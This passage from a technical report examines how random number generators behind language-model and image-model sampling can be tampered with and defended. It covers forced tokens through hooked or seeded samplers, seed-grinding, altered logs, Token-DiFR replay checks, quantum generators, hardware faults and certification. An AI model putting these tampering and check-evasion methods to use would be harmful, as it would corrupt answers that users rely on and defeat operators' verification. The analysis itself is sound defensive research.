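Suppose an attacker flips every fifth negative value to positive, as in the mildest sign attack on robustness certificates. The share of negative values falls from 50% to 40%, a gap of 0.10. Because of chance variation, the measured gap would exceed the limit in roughly one sample in five, so a single test would usually miss the attack. Untampered noise also triggers a warning in one sample in a hundred. An operator could tell these rates apart by counting warnings over thousands of tests, but could not tell from a single warning whether the noise had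 been tampered with.

The test also does not check the order of the numbers. A generator that returned the same 100 well-spread values over and over would pass every time, although anyone who had seen them once could predict all later output. Larger samples would reveal the sign attack, but not a well-made backdoor such as AES with a key the attacker knows.

Prabhu and colleagues demonstrated RNGGuard on a cruder attack, which replaced bell-curve starting weights with uniformly distributed ones. The static analysis caught it because the altered function did not call the right basic function, and the weights also failed the statistical test. If the attacker had given the uniform weights the usual average and spread, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would have been only about 0.06, which a test on 100 values would rarely have detected. After the repair, the model was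 as accurate as one that had never been attacked. But both were only about 21% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing, so this is weak evidence that the repair does no harm.

### Code in the same process

RNGGuard swaps functions in memory just as a malicious hook does, so malicious code can replace RNGGuard's versions afterwards. It could also leave those versions in place and change the function that calls them or the output token. Prabhu and colleagues did not test RNGGuard against these attacks.

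Loading RNGGuard first doesn't solve the problem. Willison (2026) noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in that March release of LiteLLM used a .pth startup file, so it ran even if the program never imported the package. Code that starts this early could tamper with whatever RNGGuard loads later.

RNGGuard would also need extending before it could protect a chatbot. The basic functions that Prabhu and colleagues list for PyTorch do not include exponential_, which supplies vLLM's sampling noise. Adding it would be easy, but other code in the same process could still attack the sampler, so a check that can withstand such an attack has to run outside that process.

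### Sampling errors that Anthropic missed

Providers already monitor their models, but this does not reliably catch faults in the sampler. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three accidental faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One, unrelated to random numbers, sent requests to the wrong type of server. The other two affected how Claude chose tokens.

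A configuration mistake on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked a question in English found a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic introduced the mistake on 25 August and reversed it on 2 September.

The second fault came from mixing levels of numerical precision. Anthropic's software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some steps with 32-bit numbers to save time. The two calculations could give different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token then sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Engineers had worked around one form of this fault in December 2024. In late August they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another bug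 in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings. It could also depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after about ten days, and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after about eighteen. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the foreign characters to the missing tokens, but Anthropic's account shows that these were separate faults.

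Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of servers. The benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the faults. User complaints finally led to the investigation.

These were accidents, so they don't show how often attacks occur. But they suggest that a deliberate change to the sampler could last at least as long, because an attacker would avoid visible errors such as Thai characters in English answers and could limit the tampering to a few customers.

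### Replaying an answer from its seed

Karvonen and colleagues published a more direct check, Token-DiFR, in November 2025. A trusted verifier replays the provider's sampling with the same seed and compares the tokens.

Token-DiFR gives the verifier's copy of the model the prompt and the finished answer together, so the verifier can judge each token given the text that came before it in that answer. Generating the answer again and comparing the two texts would not work well, because a small rounding difference can change a token, and everything after it may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

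At each position, the verifier recreates the Gumbel noise from the seed and adds it to the model's scores. It then measures how far the provider's token falls short of the best one:

δ = (ℓ[best] + T · g[best]) − (ℓ[claimed] + T · g[claimed])

Here ℓ is a token's score from the model, g is its noise and T is the temperature. In the earlier tablet example, which used a temperature of 1, the totals with untampered noise were −0.06 for "day", −0.51 for "morning", −2.81 for "evening" and −3.71 for "hour".

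| Token in the provider's answer | Gap δ |
|---|---|
| day | 0 |
| morning | 0.45 |
| evening | 2.75 |
| hour | 3.65 |

The attacker in that example forced "hour" by raising its noise from 0.90 to 5.00. The verifier's generator still produces 0.90, so the gap is 3.65. Rounding errors can swap two tokens with almost equal totals, but they rarely cause a gap that large. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removes the claimed token, the gap is infinite, and Token-DiFR replaces it with a fixed maximum.

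### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider and verifier used the same seed and settings, more than 98% of the provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. To measure how well the check works, they averaged the gaps over batches of tokens and compared honest batches with faulty ones.

The wrong-seed results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the most numerical noise. A single token from the wrong seed had a larger gap than an honest token only 57% of the time, counting ties as half, because the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and almost any seed then selects it. The figure rose to 87% with batches of 10 tokens and 99.99% with batches of 100. With false alarms limited to 1%, detection was close to perfect with 100 tokens and perfect to four decimal places with 300. An attacker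 who replaced the whole sequence of random numbers would therefore be exposed within a few paragraphs.

Rare faults are harder to find, such as the faulty sampler described earlier, which picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. A second version picked from the 32 most likely. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with results pooled from different types of graphics chip, the two-token version could not be detected from the average gap. Karvonen and colleagues then used only the largest gaps, about one in 10,000, and separated the faulty sampler from the correct ones perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They chose this method after the average had failed, so it needs testing on other faults. Using the same chips and software on both sides also solved the problem.

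A single forced token is even harder to detect. In an honest run of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.93, and the verifier's filters rejected about four more in 10,000. A gap of 3.65 in a short medical answer would deserve investigation, but a service that produced a million tokens would have about 500 honest outliers to sort through. Checking tokens against the seed is still much better than inspecting the text alone, because it shows whether "hour" should have appeared this time.

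### Who chooses the seed

A provider that can choose its seeds freely can steer the answers and still pass the replay check. It can try many seeds and record the one that gave the answer it preferred. The replay would match because every random number followed from that seed. An attacker who controls the provider's seeds could do the same.

One solution is for the customer to send a seed with each request, which vLLM allows, so that the provider has no other seeds to try. In vLLM, this makes the noise easier for a Python hook to reach, as noted earlier, but a replay can expose the hook. A customer who can run the same model might also search for a seed that produces a forbidden answer.

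The provider and customer can avoid both problems by choosing the seed together. The provider first sends the hash of a secret number, which commits the provider to that number without revealing it. The customer replies with a prompt and a number of their own, and a fixed rule combines the two numbers into the seed. A verifiable random function, which produces a number and a proof that its owner computed it correctly, can serve a similar purpose.

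The record must also be stored where the attacker cannot change it. Otherwise, malicious code could send the customer altered text and replace the logged answer with an unaltered one. A customer who kept the prompt, the seed and the answer could expose this.

### Who runs the check

The verifier needs a separate implementation of the same algorithm, preferably one that has passed known-answer tests. If both sides installed the same tampered package, the verifier's noise for "hour" would also be 5.00 and the gap would be zero. Using different hardware can also help. A small program that reproduced Anthropic's sampling bug gave correct results when the company's engineers ran it on ordinary processors.

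An independent verifier still cannot tell whether somebody else knew the numbers in advance. If a generator uses a fixed AES key, the verifier has to use the same key, so every token matches even if an outsider also knows it. Replaying an answer can catch substitution, and an agreed seed prevents the provider from searching for a convenient one, but detecting that outsiders can predict the output requires examining the algorithm and the source of its seeds.

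The verifier also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model depend on the provider or on an auditor with access. Karvonen and colleagues suggest spot checks at temperature zero when a provider doesn't support shared seeds, and they tried this on five public services. These checks can reveal a wrong or badly compressed model, but they can't test the random numbers, because the sampler doesn't use them at temperature zero.

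Karvonen and colleagues also recommend checking only a random sample of answers, to limit the computing required. This is reasonable for faults that affect many users, but if a verifier replays 1% of answers and an attacker alters only ten, there is about a 90% chance that the verifier checks none of the ten (0.99¹⁰). A provider could instead replay every answer in a sensitive service, such as medical advice. Because models process finished text faster than they write it, this would take roughly a fifth to a third of the original computing time, plus the time to read the prompt again. Some services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Karvonen and colleagues have proposed a way to replay this but have not tested it.

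### Checks that do not need the seed

A verifier without the seed can still test whether the answers look like samples from the right model. The table compares several such methods with Token-DiFR. All of them need a trusted copy of the model.

| Method | What else it needs | Forced words | An answer chosen by trying many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The seed and an independent generator | Detects large gaps | Detects it only if the provider could not choose the seed |
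| Cross-entropy | Nothing | Detects them if they are improbable enough | Usually misses it |
| Rank uniformity | About 100 extra answers per prompt | Detects a pattern over many prompts | Usually misses it |
| Activation fingerprints | Internal data from the provider | Misses them | Misses it |

The rank-based uniformity test, which Karvonen and colleagues credit to Zhu and others, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. It then uses the model's ranking of the tokens to place the service's answer among the others. If both use the same model and sampler, the answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. If somebody repeatedly forces improbable words, the service's answers will cluster at one end. A single answer at that end proves little, because about one in a hundred answers from an untampered service also falls there.

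Writing 100 extra answers for this test takes about 300 to 500 times as much computing as passing one finished answer through the model. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the test could not reliably identify models compressed to 8 bits, which Token-DiFR detects within a few thousand tokens. Token-DiFR is their own method and the rank test is a competitor, but the difference makes sense because a seed leaves far fewer acceptable answers than a probability distribution does. However, the rank test works with services that refuse to share their seeds.

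Activation fingerprints are small summaries of the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. They are very good at detecting when a provider has used the wrong model, sometimes from just two tokens, but they cannot show how the provider chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send fingerprints that match perfectly.

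## Hardware random number generators as a defence

A replay check detects tampering only after the customer has received the answer. You et al. aim to prevent tampering by taking the sampler's random numbers from a physical device that has no seed for an attacker to steal or choose.

### From physical noise to usable bits

Raw physical noise is usually uneven, so a hardware generator has to process it before use, a step engineers call extraction or conditioning. Suppose a noisy circuit produces a 1 in 60% of cases, and each bit is independent of the others. The XOR of two such bits is 1 in 48% of cases, and the XOR of four is 1 in 49.92%. This leaves fewer bits, but they are more evenly split between 0 and 1. Real devices use stronger methods because neighbouring raw bits can also depend on each other.

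Intel's processors use the AES cipher to condense the transistor noise. They test the noise before this step, because the later stages would make even a constant string of zeros look random. Intel describes a check that compares the patterns in each sample of 256 raw bits with a mathematical model of the noise source. A second check stops the generator if too few of the last 256 samples were healthy. When the processor starts, it also runs these tests on deliberately bad bits to confirm that the tests detect them.

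The CSPRNG behind the RDRAND instruction produces at most 1,022 numbers of 64 bits before it takes a new seed. A program can join several 64-bit numbers from RDSEED, the instruction for seeding other generators, to make a seed of any strength, since each extra number multiplies the possibilities an attacker has to try by 2⁶⁴. If either instruction fails to deliver a number, it clears a status bit called the carry flag. The program has to check this flag because a failed call leaves a zero where the random number should be.

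You et al. used a plug-in card that measures quantum noise in light. Such a device splits a laser beam between two detectors, and the difference between their readings fluctuates because of the quantum properties of empty space. The card multiplies the raw bits by a fixed grid of zeros and ones (a Toeplitz matrix), so each output bit is the XOR of a different selection of raw bits. It delivers 600 megabits per second. According to quantum theory, nothing that exists before the measurement determines its result, whereas thermal noise is unpredictable only in practice.

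### The experiments with text and images

You et al. tested their attack 100 times on a sampler that used the Mersenne Twister and 100 times on one that used quantum random numbers. The attack forced the target text in every Mersenne Twister trial and in none of the quantum trials.

The paper puts the attack's remaining chance of success at about one divided by the vocabulary size, but its proof gives the probability that the model would have chosen the target anyway. In the tablet example, the dangerous word "hour" would still appear once in a hundred answers. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

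The median time per token rose by 0.6%, from 12.58 to 12.65 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of tokens exceed, rose by 59% to 21.30 milliseconds. You et al. attribute this to page faults, which are pauses while the operating system fetches part of a file into memory, and say that locking the file in memory would prevent them. This does not fit their design, because the sampler reads one 8-byte number per token in sequence and a page of memory usually holds 4,096 bytes. It should therefore need a new page only once in 512 tokens, which is too rare to explain the rise in the 95th percentile. Something else probably slowed the other tokens. The effect on a whole answer would be small, because the average time rose by only 3.1%.

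The image experiments in *DiffusionHijack* used the same type of card. The table shows the average similarity (SSIM) between pictures, where 1 means identical. A higher η adds more fresh noise at each step.

| Model | Attack | Attack with quantum starting noise | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, η = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
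| Stable Diffusion 1.5, η = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| SDXL | 1.00 | 0.402 | 0.400 |

With quantum noise, the pictures varied as much as they did without an attack, probably because of how the noise was supplied and not because it was quantum. The attack replaces the function that normally draws the starting noise. The defence passes in a ready-made block of noise through an optional input in the image software, so the program never calls the tampered function for its starting noise. Noise from an ordinary software generator, supplied the same way, should have worked just as well, but neither paper includes this comparison. *DiffusionHijack* acknowledges that the operating system's entropy pool and RDRAND would be "immune" to both versions of its attack.

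The defence may also be incomplete when η is above zero. The optional input supplies only the starting noise, and the program draws fresh noise at every later step. As the paper describes the defence, this later noise would still come from the generator whose seed the attacker chose. The similarity scores would not show this, because different starting noise is enough to make the pictures differ.

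### Hooking the new source

You et al. reject a CSPRNG as a defence because an attacker can hook it. They argue that a quantum card is safer because it is a separate device with "an independent trust boundary". To change its output, an attacker would need access to the hardware or control of the driver, which is harder than altering a software library.

This is true of the numbers as they leave the card, but to choose a token, the sampler has to call a function that fetches the next number, and that function is ordinary software in the same process. In the tablet example, the card might supply 0.31, which selects "day". A hook on the fetching function could discard it and return 0.995, which selects "hour". The attacker in the text experiments already runs code in the process and can read the model's probabilities, so they could easily hook one more function. Intel's validation document for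 its own generator draws the security boundary around the circuit on the chip, which also excludes anything software does with the numbers afterwards.

Neither paper reports a trial in which the attacker hooked the new source. The experiments therefore show only that an attack on one function fails when the program stops using that function. The watermark experiment described earlier suggests that an adapted attack can still work, since the promoted words stayed well above their natural rate even with quantum random numbers.

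For the text experiments, You et al. generated 50 million numbers with the card in advance and stored them in a 400 MB file on the same machine. An attacker who could write to this file could replace the numbers. An attacker who could only read it would have to find the sampler's place in the file to predict the numbers it would use next. There are 50 million possible places, or about 26 bits of uncertainty, which is little more than the clock seed in TensorFlow Federated has.

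The file also breaks the security proof's assumption that the attacker's information is fixed before the quantum measurement and so can't be correlated with the result. The measurement takes place long before the number is used, and the attacker can copy the file in the meantime. *DiffusionHijack* instead proves that a block of noise prepared by the attacker has no chance of matching the card's output, but an attacker who substitutes the noise doesn't need a match. This theorem is also a weak reason to prefer quantum noise, because a CSPRNG with a secret 256-bit seed would produce a given block with a probability of at most around 2⁻²⁵⁶.

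| What the attacker does | Effect of switching to a quantum card |
|---|---|
| Guesses the seed or recovers the generator's state | Stops the attack |
| Chooses the seed | Stops the attack if all the numbers come from the card |
| Hooks only the old generator | Stops the attack, as any other source would |
| Hooks the function that fetches the card's numbers | None |
| Copies or replaces a file of stored numbers | None |
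| Changes the probabilities or the chosen token | None |

You and colleagues also say that statistical tests can monitor the card's output while it runs. Such tests would not detect an attacker who substitutes a few numbers in a million. Their own check of the card shows how little one test can establish. It gave a P-value above 0.99, which they take as confirmation that the numbers are evenly spread, but a perfect source gives a value that high only once in a hundred tests, when the numbers happen to be unusually even.

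### Speed

You et al. say that 600 megabits per second is far more than a language model needs. This is true for their sampler, which uses one random number per token, but most serving programs use Gumbel-max sampling, which needs a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 32 bits per noise value, each generated token requires 4.8 megabits. The card could therefore supply only 125 tokens per second, shared among all the server's users, and the stored file would run out after 333 tokens.

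Intel puts RDRAND's upper limit at 800 megabytes per second for the whole processor, more than ten times the card's 75. At that limit, RDRAND could supply about 1,300 tokens per second, but a busy server might still need more. An operator could reduce the demand by applying top-k first and drawing noise only for the remaining candidates. With 50 candidates, each generated token would need 1,600 bits, and the card could supply 375,000 tokens per second. The card is fast enough for images, since the starting noise for a picture takes about 65 kilobytes and the picture takes seconds to generate.

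Storage also makes replay checks difficult, because with full Gumbel-max sampling the operator would have to keep 300 megabytes of noise for a 500-token answer.

### Seeding a secure generator from hardware

A CSPRNG seeded from hardware avoids these problems. Linux already works this way, using a 32-byte seed as the key of its stream cipher (Donenfeld, 2022, *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*). A sampler could do the same, with a fresh seed for each conversation. At 32 bytes per seed, either the card or a processor could seed more than two million conversations per second. For a replay, the operator would store 32 bytes instead of 300 megabytes.

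The operator gives up protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but this matters little in practice. A hook can still replace the output, as it can with a quantum card.

Storing the seed also weakens security. Linux overwrites the cipher's key after each use so that someone who breaks in later can't work out numbers it has already generated. An operator who keeps seeds for auditors loses this protection for the recorded answers, and so has to guard the records.

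The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees no general need for quantum random number generators. In its August 2025 white paper, *Quantum networking technologies*, the agency lists machine learning among the uses that need unpredictable numbers and writes that classical generators "have met these needs for many years, and continue to do so". It does see possible advantages in quantum devices, because they could in theory generate entropy much faster and precise models of their components could quickly reveal when the source was getting worse. The agency wants more research on how to verify the devices and build them into larger systems.

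ETSI, a European standards body, is more favourable to quantum generators but identifies practical obstacles. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) describes them as still slower than a classical source combined with a PRNG, and suggests that demanding applications may need to use a quantum source to seed a PRNG. ETSI also notes that the special components are expensive and that no general standard exists for connecting a quantum generator to other equipment. Each model may therefore need its own driver and library, both of which the deployer would also have to trust.

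*DiffusionHijack* ranks quantum cards above processor generators partly because processor generators require trust in the manufacturer, but quantum cards require it too. The card used in the experiments came from a company in Hefei, and a buyer can't inspect its circuits any more than those of an Intel processor. If a dishonest manufacturer replaced the quantum source with AES and a fixed key, the output would still pass every statistical test.

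### AMD's silent failure

Hardware from an honest manufacturer can also fail. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the RDSEED instruction sometimes returned zero falsely while reporting success. The kernel developer Gregory Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, reproduced the fault by running two tasks on every core, one calling RDSEED continually and the other using about 90% of the memory. More than 10% of the results reported as successful were then zero, whereas a working generator returns a 32-bit zero about once in four billion calls.

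Suppose a program joined four such 32-bit numbers into a 128-bit seed, and each number had an independent 10% chance of being a false zero. About 34% of its seeds would contain at least one false zero, and one in 10,000 would be all zeros. If the failures came in bursts, as they might on an overloaded machine, all-zero seeds would be more common.

AMD confirmed that the fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the RDSEED instruction but not the 64-bit form. It rated the flaw high severity because an attacker with access to the machine could influence the numbers. Linux on 64-bit systems uses the unaffected form for its own generator, so the direct danger was to other programs that called RDSEED themselves.

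Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random number code, asked whether the fault also affected RDRAND. Donenfeld pointed out that if zeros had reached the seed of the chip's CSPRNG, its output would still have looked random and outsiders would have struggled to notice. Borislav Petkov of AMD replied that, as far as Petkov knew, RDRAND was not affected. Only the manufacturer could answer the question, because a weak seed behind a cipher can't be seen from outside, unlike zeros in RDSEED's output, which are easy to find.

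The kernel developers largely agreed on how serious a silent failure was. Anvin (2025), in *x86/amd*, wrote that RDSEED "must not" be allowed to fail silently on any vendor's chip, and recommended blocking it broadly until AMD knew the extent of the fault. The fix in Price (2025), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, marks RDSEED as unavailable unless the processor has new enough microcode. The Linux distribution CachyOS had built its desktop software to require the instruction, so after the fix some users could no longer reach the graphical interface. Pavel Machek, another developer, described the choice as one between a security bug and a broken boot.

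Software can also waste a good hardware seed by using it in an insecure generator. While discussing the fix, Donenfeld looked at Qt, the toolkit behind that desktop software, and found that its documentation described a Mersenne Twister, which is unsuitable for cryptography, as "securely seeded". Given that wording, a music player's developer had made the understandable mistake of using it to create strings meant for cryptography. Donenfeld advised that such programs request random numbers from the kernel instead of calling the processor's instructions themselves.

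### Hidden changes to a chip

A manufacturer, or someone in its factory, could also weaken a generator on purpose with a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed one for the generator in Intel's processors. It would change the doping (the impurities that control how silicon conducts) of a few transistors, fixing most of the generator's internal state at values the attacker knew. The wiring would look the same under an optical microscope. With only 32 unknown bits left, the output still passed NIST's statistical tests, and the design also passed the chip's start-up self-test. An attacker who could try a billion possibilities per second would find the state in about four seconds.

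Becker and colleagues worked from the published design and did not produce an altered Intel processor. There is no public evidence that anyone has put such a Trojan into a commercial processor. The risk applies to quantum generators as well as those that use classical noise, because a Trojan in a quantum card could act on the electronics behind the light detectors.

### Why Linux mixes its sources

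Linux combines several sources of randomness so that one bad source can't control the output, but whether this works depends on how they are combined. Suppose the other sources have produced the bits 1011 and the kernel adds the processor's bits by XOR. A malicious processor that could read the first value could return 1011 as well, making the result 0000. Older versions of Linux used XOR in several places. Since 2022 the kernel has instead hashed the processor's bits together with the other sources, using a cryptographic hash. To force a particular 256-bit result, the processor would have to find an input that hashes to it, which is computationally infeasible. Donenfeld concludes that RDSEED now either contributes something or does nothing, "but never hurts".

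Mixing a hardware generator's output with other inputs does not fully protect against a malicious processor. If the processor knew the other inputs, it could try several values and return the one whose hash best served the attacker, as in the trick that Dodis and colleagues used against a fixed hash. Fixing eight bits of the result would take about 256 attempts. Such a processor could more easily alter the kernel's calculations directly, so for most deployers mixing is useful mainly as protection against faults and predictable sources.

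Mixing also helps only if enough of the entropy comes from a trustworthy source. Donenfeld explains that Linux keeps a single count of the entropy it has gathered, so one bad source could account for nearly all of it. If only 40 bits were unknown, an attacker testing a billion possibilities per second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Some other operating systems divide their entropy among several pools to limit this problem, and Donenfeld has considered a similar change for Linux.

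### Virtual machines and untrusted hosts

Many AI services run on virtual machines, which share a physical server and depend on its host software. If an operator saves a running virtual machine and starts two copies, both begin with the same entropy pool and produce the same random numbers. Linux copies could once keep doing this for up to five minutes, until the kernel next refreshed its pool. Donenfeld added a driver that lets supporting hosts notify the kernel of the copying, which cuts the delay to microseconds. The driver helps only if the host is trustworthy and the numbers come from the kernel. A PRNG already running inside PyTorch would continue from the same state in both copies.

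A trusted execution environment protects a program or virtual machine from the host. The processor encrypts the protected memory, so the cloud company's software can't read the sampler's seed or insert a hook. But the host still controls the virtual disk, the network and the timing of interrupts, which are the sources of randomness that Linux normally mixes. Donenfeld (2024) concludes in *x86/coco* that this leaves only RDRAND. When Linux starts inside a protected virtual machine, it therefore requires 256 bits from RDRAND and stops if it can't get them. On an ordinary computer, it would continue with its other sources.

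Such a machine must therefore trust the processor's generator completely, and mixing can no longer compensate for a fault or a Trojan. In his first draft of the change, Donenfeld also warned that a host could make RDRAND fail by controlling when the virtual machine runs. Stopping is the right response to such a failure, since a server that does not start does less damage than one that starts with a guessable seed.

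A separate quantum card would not easily solve this problem. Its data would pass through equipment that the host controls, so the host could read, repeat or replace the numbers. To prevent this, the card would have to prove its identity to the virtual machine and encrypt everything it sent. Without such protection, the card's separate trust boundary is a disadvantage.

### Attesting the sampler

Trusted execution can help against hooks because it protects the code that uses the random numbers. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads into the protected machine and signs the hash. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of a server image that contains the model's sampler. A customer, or a service that holds the key to the encrypted weights, can then check the processor's signature and refuse to cooperate if the signed hash differs from the published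 one. An altered sampler would change the hash, provided the hash covers every file the program runs.

Language models also need a GPU, and some recent GPUs can join the protected environment. A confidential GPU prevents the host from accessing its memory, signs a statement about its own firmware and encrypts its traffic with the processor. The processor can therefore obtain a 256-bit seed from RDRAND and send it over the encrypted link to the GPU, which generates the noise and selects the token. This protected path needs neither a stored file of random numbers nor a driver on the host.

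Attestation shows which code started but not whether that code is sound. If the operator installed a tampered NumPy before computing the published hash, the processor would correctly attest the tampered version. The expected hash therefore has to come from an independent rebuild of reviewed source code. The image must also prevent new code from running later. The malware in LiteLLM could fetch further code from its server while it ran, which a hash taken at start-up would not cover.

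The signature also depends on keys inside the processor, which people with physical access can sometimes extract. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack recovered such keys from Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000, connected between the processor and its memory. Someone with those keys can sign a false statement that an unmodified sampler is running. A dishonest data centre has the necessary physical access, unlike an attacker who only publishes a malicious package. A customer worried about the data centre would still want to replay some answers from an agreed seed on a machine elsewhere.

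## Certification and publicly verifiable randomness

Few deployers can examine a processor's noise circuit themselves, but accredited laboratories do part of this work under government schemes. NIST and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) run the two best-known schemes, both written for cryptography.

### What a laboratory examines

*Getting Randomness Right* (McKay, 2026) summarises NIST's rules, which come in three parts. SP 800-90A specifies approved CSPRNGs, SP 800-90B sets requirements for entropy sources, and SP 800-90C explains how to combine the two into a complete generator. The maker of an encryption library or other product that contains such a generator can apply for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. BSI's rules are called AIS 20/31.

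*Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by NIST and BSI staff, compares the two agencies' schemes. The table shows what the laboratory bases its work on.

| Rules | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-90A | Deterministic algorithm | The developer's outputs for inputs that the laboratory supplies |
| SP 800-90B | Entropy source | At least a million samples for each platform, data from restarts, and design documents |
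| SP 800-90C | Complete generator | A report on how the parts fit together |
| AIS 20/31 | Either kind of generator | A prototype, its documentation, and proof that it meets the class the developer claims |

Testing the algorithm catches programming mistakes, but it would not have exposed the backdoor in Dual EC, because a correct implementation of a backdoored standard gives all the expected answers. In the US scheme, the developer collects the noise samples, so a dishonest developer could send samples from a sound chip and sell a different one.

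NIST published the final version of SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, in September 2025 (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025). One of its four designs is a tree of generators, in which the processor could seed the operating system's generator, which then seeds those in applications. This resembles the path from transistor noise to token described earlier. All the generators must be on the same computing platform, and McKay's slides add that nobody may clone a tree, which rules out copied virtual machines that share a state.

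NIST also requires every generator in the tree to use an approved algorithm. Linux normally uses the ChaCha20 cipher, which is not on NIST's list, but a generator without a NIST certificate is not necessarily insecure. AIS 20/31 defines seven classes of requirements instead of listing approved algorithms, and the developer has to prove that a design meets one of them. This has allowed BSI to assess Linux's own generator, and its *Overview of Linux kernels* (2025) covers the kernels that qualify under stated assumptions about their configuration and hardware.

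### Estimating min-entropy

Both schemes measure unpredictability mainly by min-entropy, which depends on an attacker's best single guess. If the likeliest outcome has probability p, the min-entropy in bits is:

H = −log₂ p

A noise circuit that produces a 1 60% of the time has a min-entropy of 0.74 per raw bit, so a 256-bit seed needs at least 348 raw bits. The more familiar Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, would be 0.97.

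The laboratory has to estimate p from the samples. The simplest method in SP 800-90B takes the frequency of the most common value and adds a safety margin of 2.576 standard errors. For 600,000 ones in a million bits, this gives an upper limit of 60.13% for p and a min-entropy of 0.734 bits per sample. The sequence 010101… would score almost a full bit by this method, although anyone can predict it. If samples may depend on each other, the laboratory uses ten estimators, some of which measure how well each bit can be predicted from earlier ones, and takes the lowest result. If the developer's own estimate is lower still, the laboratory uses that instead.

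AES with a fixed key would score high on all ten estimators, although anyone who knows the key can predict its output. In their 2026 comparison, Barker and colleagues write that statistical methods that treat the source as a black box "can only serve as a sanity check". A trustworthy estimate depends on understanding the physical process. For physical sources, AIS 20/31 therefore requires a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the circuit produces its bits, supported by technical arguments. In 2022, NIST announced plans to emphasise such models in later revisions of its own series.

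Certified sources also have to test themselves while they run. One of NIST's tests raises an alarm if the same value repeats too many times in a row. If the designer accepts about one false alarm per million samples, the alarm for the 60% circuit would go off at 29 identical bits. These tests examine the raw noise, so they can miss a fault that arises between the noise source and the program that asked for a number.

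### When a certified product changes

A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers particular versions of a product on particular platforms. After changing the product, the developer has to submit it again. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) lists different routes for doing so, including ones for new operating environments, fixes for published vulnerabilities, and changes that do not affect security. Until NIST accepts a fix, an operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

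Entropy sources have their own certificates. According to NIST's *Entropy Validation Announcements*, several products can cite the same certificate without further tests of the source. This saves work, but a mistake in one evaluation affects every product that relies on that certificate.

Laboratories may also miss faults that appear only in certain conditions, such as AMD's false zeros, which appeared when programs put the processor and memory under heavy load. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* strongly recommends evaluating physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and requires this after 31 December 2026. But testing at different temperatures or voltages might not have revealed AMD's fault.

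### Certified servers with uncertified samplers

Suppose a provider runs vLLM on an operating system whose FIPS-validated module supplies sound random numbers for encrypted connections. vLLM starts from its default seed of 0 and generates its noise with Philox on the GPU, without taking any random numbers from the module. The provider can truthfully advertise validated cryptography, even though anyone can look up the sampler's seed. This breaks no rule, because FIPS 140-3 governs cryptographic functions and choosing a token isn't one.

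Seeding Philox from the validated module would be an improvement, but the certificate would not cover the numbers Philox generated from that seed. Philox is not an approved algorithm in the US scheme. It would also fail the least demanding German class for deterministic generators, which requires at least 246 bits of internal state with 240 bits of min-entropy. PyTorch's version has 192 bits of state, and its seed provides at most 64 bits of entropy. NumPy's PCG64 has about 255 bits of state, but NumPy fills it from a 128-bit seed by default. Cryptanalysts showed in 2020 how to reconstruct PCG64's seed from its output.

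In SP 800-90C, Barker and colleagues use "shall" for requirements that a laboratory can test and "must" for those that it may not be able to test, such as actions by a system administrator. Connecting PyTorch to a certified generator would be one such action. The steps that turn uniform numbers into bell-curve noise also lie outside the certified module, so someone could flip the signs of the noise without affecting the certificate.

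### Proposals for a machine learning standard

Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its guidelines on random number testing for machine learning systems on which safety or security depends. Prabhu and colleagues also call for new standards and point out that machine learning often needs numbers with a specific distribution, which cryptographic rules do not cover.

Their list of what each use requires could be a starting point. Shuffling needs every order to be equally likely, and randomised smoothing needs bell-curve noise. The right spread for a network's initial weights depends on the layer's size. One common rule gives a standard deviation of √(2/512), or 0.0625, for a layer with 512 inputs. This value can't be built into a general test suite, so the developer would have to state it. In their list, only differential privacy also needs a CSPRNG, both for its noise and for choosing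 which training examples go into each batch.

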